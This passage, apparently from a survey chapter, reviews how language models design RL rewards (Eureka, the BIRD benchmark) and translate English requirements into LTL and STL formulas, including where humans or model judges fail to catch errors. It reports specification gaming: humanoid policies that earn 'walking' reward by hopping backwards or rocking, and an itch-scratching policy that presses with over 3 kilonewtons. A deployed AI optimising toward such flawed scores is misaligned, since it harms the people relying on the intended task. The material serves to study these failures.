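In one run, Eureka had to produce a reward for a simulated robot arm that presses a button. The language model wrote eight candidates, and all eight ran. Eureka trained a policy on each for a million steps, and the policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. Eureka kept the best reward and gave the model a record of how the values of that reward's components, such as reaching and pressing, had changed during training. The model then revised the reward.

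Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, also found that results varied widely. Their average candidate failed, so they needed several runs to find a good one. A system that generates many bad rewards can still work well, but only if the scoring in step 4 identifies the good ones.

### What improves the loop

The Anthropic and Edinburgh researchers built BIRD, a benchmark that implements 14 published methods in one framework. They compared six of the methods on 21 simulated tasks, mostly in robotics, and had Claude Opus 5 write all the rewards. Five of the six methods trained 40 policies per search. REvolve, which develops several groups of rewards side by side, scored best on three of the four sets of tasks. The other five methods performed about as well as each other.

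The four of the 30 design choices that clearly helped were:

- judging each candidate by the training checkpoint with the highest return under that candidate's own reward
- scoring candidates by whether the policy completes the task
- summarising the feedback before giving it to the model
- letting the model see the last four turns of the search

Other plausible ideas, such as adding reward-engineering tips to the prompt, had no clear benefit. The researchers then combined a few simple choices into two new methods, which ranked first and second overall.

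Most of the rewards were weighted sums, and later rounds of revision mainly adjusted the weights, much as the designers of driving rewards did. The researchers measured how far each round's best reward was from the reward that comes with the benchmark. On their scale, 0 means that two rewards have the same best policies, while random rewards scored about 0.65 on the robot-arm tasks. Three of the four methods scored about 0.2 on these tasks, and the average distance for all four rose slightly over five rounds. Overall, a smaller distance did not predict a better-trained policy. The revisions may therefore have made rewards easier to learn from without bringing them closer to the benchmark's objective.

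### High scores for strange behaviour

To find out what the scores meant, two of the study's authors watched 257 clips of trained policies and rated how fully each policy completed its task and how natural its behaviour looked. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark's scores for the same clips, both on a scale from 0 to 1. As with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation of 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation.

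| Tasks | Clips | Average score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving objects with a robot arm | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Simple simulated bodies | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assisting a patient | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Walking and crawling humanoid | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The low correlations for the assistive and humanoid tasks seem to have different causes. On the assistive tasks, raters gave higher scores than the benchmark did. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the raters often couldn't see whether the tool was touching its target, so the benchmark score may well be more accurate than their ratings. On the humanoid tasks, the benchmark gave credit for movements that the raters didn't consider walking or crawling.

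Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the return that the benchmark counts as success, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the learning algorithm had merely found odd policies, the researchers wrote two simple movement scripts by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned comparable rewards.

People, not a language model, wrote this reward. For walking, it multiplies terms for an upright posture, a speed close to 1 metre per second, and low effort. None of these terms describes a gait. Few people would describe the hopping as walking, but whether it is an error depends on what the benchmark's designers wanted.

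A fault on one of the assistive tasks was more dangerous. A policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, which is roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain.

On the assistive and humanoid tasks, BIRD hides the benchmark's reward from the model that writes the candidate rewards, but most of the methods use it to rank those candidates. If the benchmark's reward favours hopping, the search will keep whichever model-written reward produces the best hopping. The human error is then in the score instead of the training reward, and a more capable search will exploit it more thoroughly.

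The study had only two raters, and both knew its purpose, although they did not know which method had produced a clip. Only 24 clips had completion ratings from both raters. For the assistive tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0 to 0.76, so the estimate of 0.36 is weak evidence by itself. The finding from the hopping script does not depend on sample size, because a single policy is enough to show that the reward can be earned without walking.

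### Having a model choose the score as well

Some systems don't use a human-written score. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) uses a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, to help compare trained drivers in a racing simulator. Cardenoso and Caarls have a language model derive the measures of success from descriptions of the system and the objective.

This avoids faults in a benchmark's reward, but the judging model can make its own errors. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the model that judged clips was about as accurate as the human raters on poor policies. On policies with high scores, its ratings differed from the benchmark's by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. It was therefore least reliable at telling a good policy from a very good one. The model also scored some clips in which the camera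 angle hid the outcome. The researchers noticed this only when they looked at the clips themselves, and then re-rendered those clips.

They also found that some of the task descriptions were inaccurate. BIRD gives the same description to the model that writes the rewards and the model that judges the results, so if the description is wrong, the judge may approve a policy because it does the wrong thing well. Only someone who knows the intended task can catch this.

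### How accurately models translate English into formulas

Writing a temporal formula usually involves no training runs. The model reads an English requirement and returns a formula, and a program can check whether the formula is logically equivalent to a correct one. The table shows the results from *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026). The last column gives the results for a small language model that was trained on each kind of sentence and can run on a robot's own computer.

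| Sentences to translate into LTL | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot instructions that name places and objects | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.1% |
| Sentences about five colours, with nested operators | 74.0% | 73.3% | 52.2% |
| Commands to a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% | 83.6% |

The sentences about colours come from *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), which found that models succeeded less often as formulas grew and as temporal operators were nested more deeply. The length of the English sentence had a less consistent effect.

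On two of the three sets, the large models had lower error rates than any group in the human surveys. The comparison is only approximate because the surveys used questions chosen to reveal misunderstandings. Some of the model benchmarks may also be easier than real requirements. For example, a language model had reworded the rover commands, and every command combined patterns from a fixed list. Schön and colleagues note that instructions written by people are scarce.

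A formula can also have the right structure but refer to the wrong things. In *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025), older tools, including nl2spec (2023), which let users correct the translation of parts of a sentence, got only 26% to 60% of complete translations right. The tools handled the temporal structure well but often failed to connect words to the right propositions. For example, if "the loading bay" means bay 1, the formula F bay_2 is well formed but specifies the wrong destination.

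### Whether models make the mistakes people make

Like many of the people in the surveys, models tend to write formulas that are grammatical but have the wrong meaning. *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* (Danso, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models on several sets of questions, some taken from the 2022 study of human errors. The models did much better on syntax than on meaning. In another test, on 56 security requirements, the most common fault was a temporal operator that covered too much or too little of the formula.

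The notation also affected the models' results, which improved substantially when Danso and colleagues asked the models to complete Python code that builds the formula instead of writing the formula directly.

*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) gives an example of an operator in the wrong place. For the instruction to go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there, a model wrote

F(monument₃ ∧ photo) ∧ G monument₃

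The second part requires the robot to be at the monument from the very first state. If it starts anywhere else, no plan can satisfy the formula. The correct version puts the G inside the brackets, so that the robot has to stay only after it arrives:

F(monument₃ ∧ photo ∧ G monument₃)

Other errors concern when a condition applies. One requirement in Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, is that any time a vehicle reaches a parking zone, its parking planner must become active within 2 seconds. A small model translated this into STL as

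$$G_{[0,2]}(\text{zone}\rightarrow\text{planner})$$

This formula covers only the first 2 seconds of the run, and within them it requires the planner to be active immediately. The model had counted the 2 seconds from the start of the run instead of from the vehicle's arrival. Some people made a similar mistake when they counted "next" from the first state. A correct formula is

$$G_{[0,\infty)}(\text{zone}\rightarrow F_{[0,2]}\,\text{planner})$$

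*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports a related error by GPT-4o on an aerospace requirement. The model's formula wrongly required an output to be set as soon as the system entered a mode.

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), several models reversed the "if … then" in the same requirement. If the same error changed G(call → F visit), which requires a robot to answer every call, to G(visit → F call), a robot that ignores every call and never visits anyone would satisfy the formula.

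Models and people therefore make some of the same kinds of error, though the examples don't show whether the causes are the same. A model's errors also depend heavily on its size, and the parking example comes from a model with 3 billion parameters, far smaller than those engineers would normally use.

### Whether users notice a wrong translation

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, warns that a program may check an unsafe plan against a wrong formula and find no violations. The user is often the only safeguard, but people are poor at judging whether a formula is right. One alternative is to translate the formula back into English and ask the user to check the translation.

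Ye and Yin built a system around this idea, in which a language model translates a requirement into STL. The system then describes the formula in English without seeing the original requirement, because it might otherwise repeat the requirement instead of saying what the formula means. The user either accepts the description or explains what is wrong, in which case the model tries again, for up to ten rounds.

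In one example, a blind had to remain closed for the next 5 minutes. The model used F where it needed G, so the English description read "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds". After being told that the blind must stay closed throughout, the model wrote the correct formula.

Ye and Yin tested seven models on 500 requirements written by experts. The two strongest models got about 89% right on the first attempt, and the system accepted a formula for 99.2% of requirements within ten rounds. In a separate test on a smaller set, one of these models reached 99.5% when given specific corrections, but only 89.9% when just told to try again.

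Language models played the user in these tests. Experts checked 634 of the formulas that the automatic judge had accepted and found 629 correct. This is good evidence that the judge is reliable when it accepts a formula, but it does not show whether people would notice the errors.

Ye and Yin also ran 280 sessions with real users, who accepted a formula in 202 of them. With the four strongest models, users accepted a formula in 154 of 160 sessions. The expert check covered only formulas that the automatic judge had accepted, so the user study shows how often people were satisfied with a formula but not how often that formula was correct.

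In another experiment, they made the automatic judge wrongly accept 10% of bad formulas, which gives a rough idea of the effect of careless approval. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the share of requirements with an accepted formula rose to 92%, while the share with a correct one fell from 76% to 62.5%. For the strongest model in the test, accuracy fell only from 99.5% to 97.4%, because it rarely produced a wrong formula.

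Real users may miss more than 10% of errors. If a model is right 89% of the time and users accept half of its wrong first attempts, about 5.5% of all requirements get a wrong formula in the first round alone. In the capture-the-flag experiment, people judged specifications no better in English than in symbols. Ye and Yin's users have an easier task, because they compare a description with what they want instead of searching for a losing plan. But an English description can bring back the ambiguity that the formula removed. A description of the formula "motor U destination", for example, would probably contain the word "until", which some readers misunderstand.

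Concrete traces avoid this problem. PICK, the tool that asks users to judge traces, can take its candidate formulas from a language model. Prasad and colleagues illustrate this with the requirement that a red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first. The two traces below were made up for this example, and in both the light stays off after the last state shown.

| Candidate formula | off, on, off … | on, on, off … |
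|---|---|---|
| red ∧ F G ¬red | false | true |
| ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red) | true | false |

A user who wants the light on exactly once will accept the first trace and reject the second, which leaves only the correct formula. In the user study of PICK with LTL, the candidates were people's answers from the earlier surveys, so the study did not test whether users can also reject a current model's errors.

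### What people still have to do

If the owner of the parcel robot asks a model to turn "Deliver the parcel and stay off the wet floor" into a formula, a good model will probably write F office ∧ G ¬wet. This formula has no deadline because the sentence has none. In Ye and Yin's test set, 43 of the 500 requirements lacked necessary detail, such as a threshold or a time limit. A model can prompt the owner for a missing deadline, but only the owner knows when the parcel has to arrive.

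If the owner asks for a reward instead, someone must decide how to score the trained robots. A score that counts only delivered parcels will favour rewards that send the robot across the wet floor, because that route is faster. The owner could have a model choose the score, but would then have to check that choice.

The owner also has to approve the result, and needs the right evidence to do so. A video of a successful delivery is not enough if the camera doesn't show the floor.
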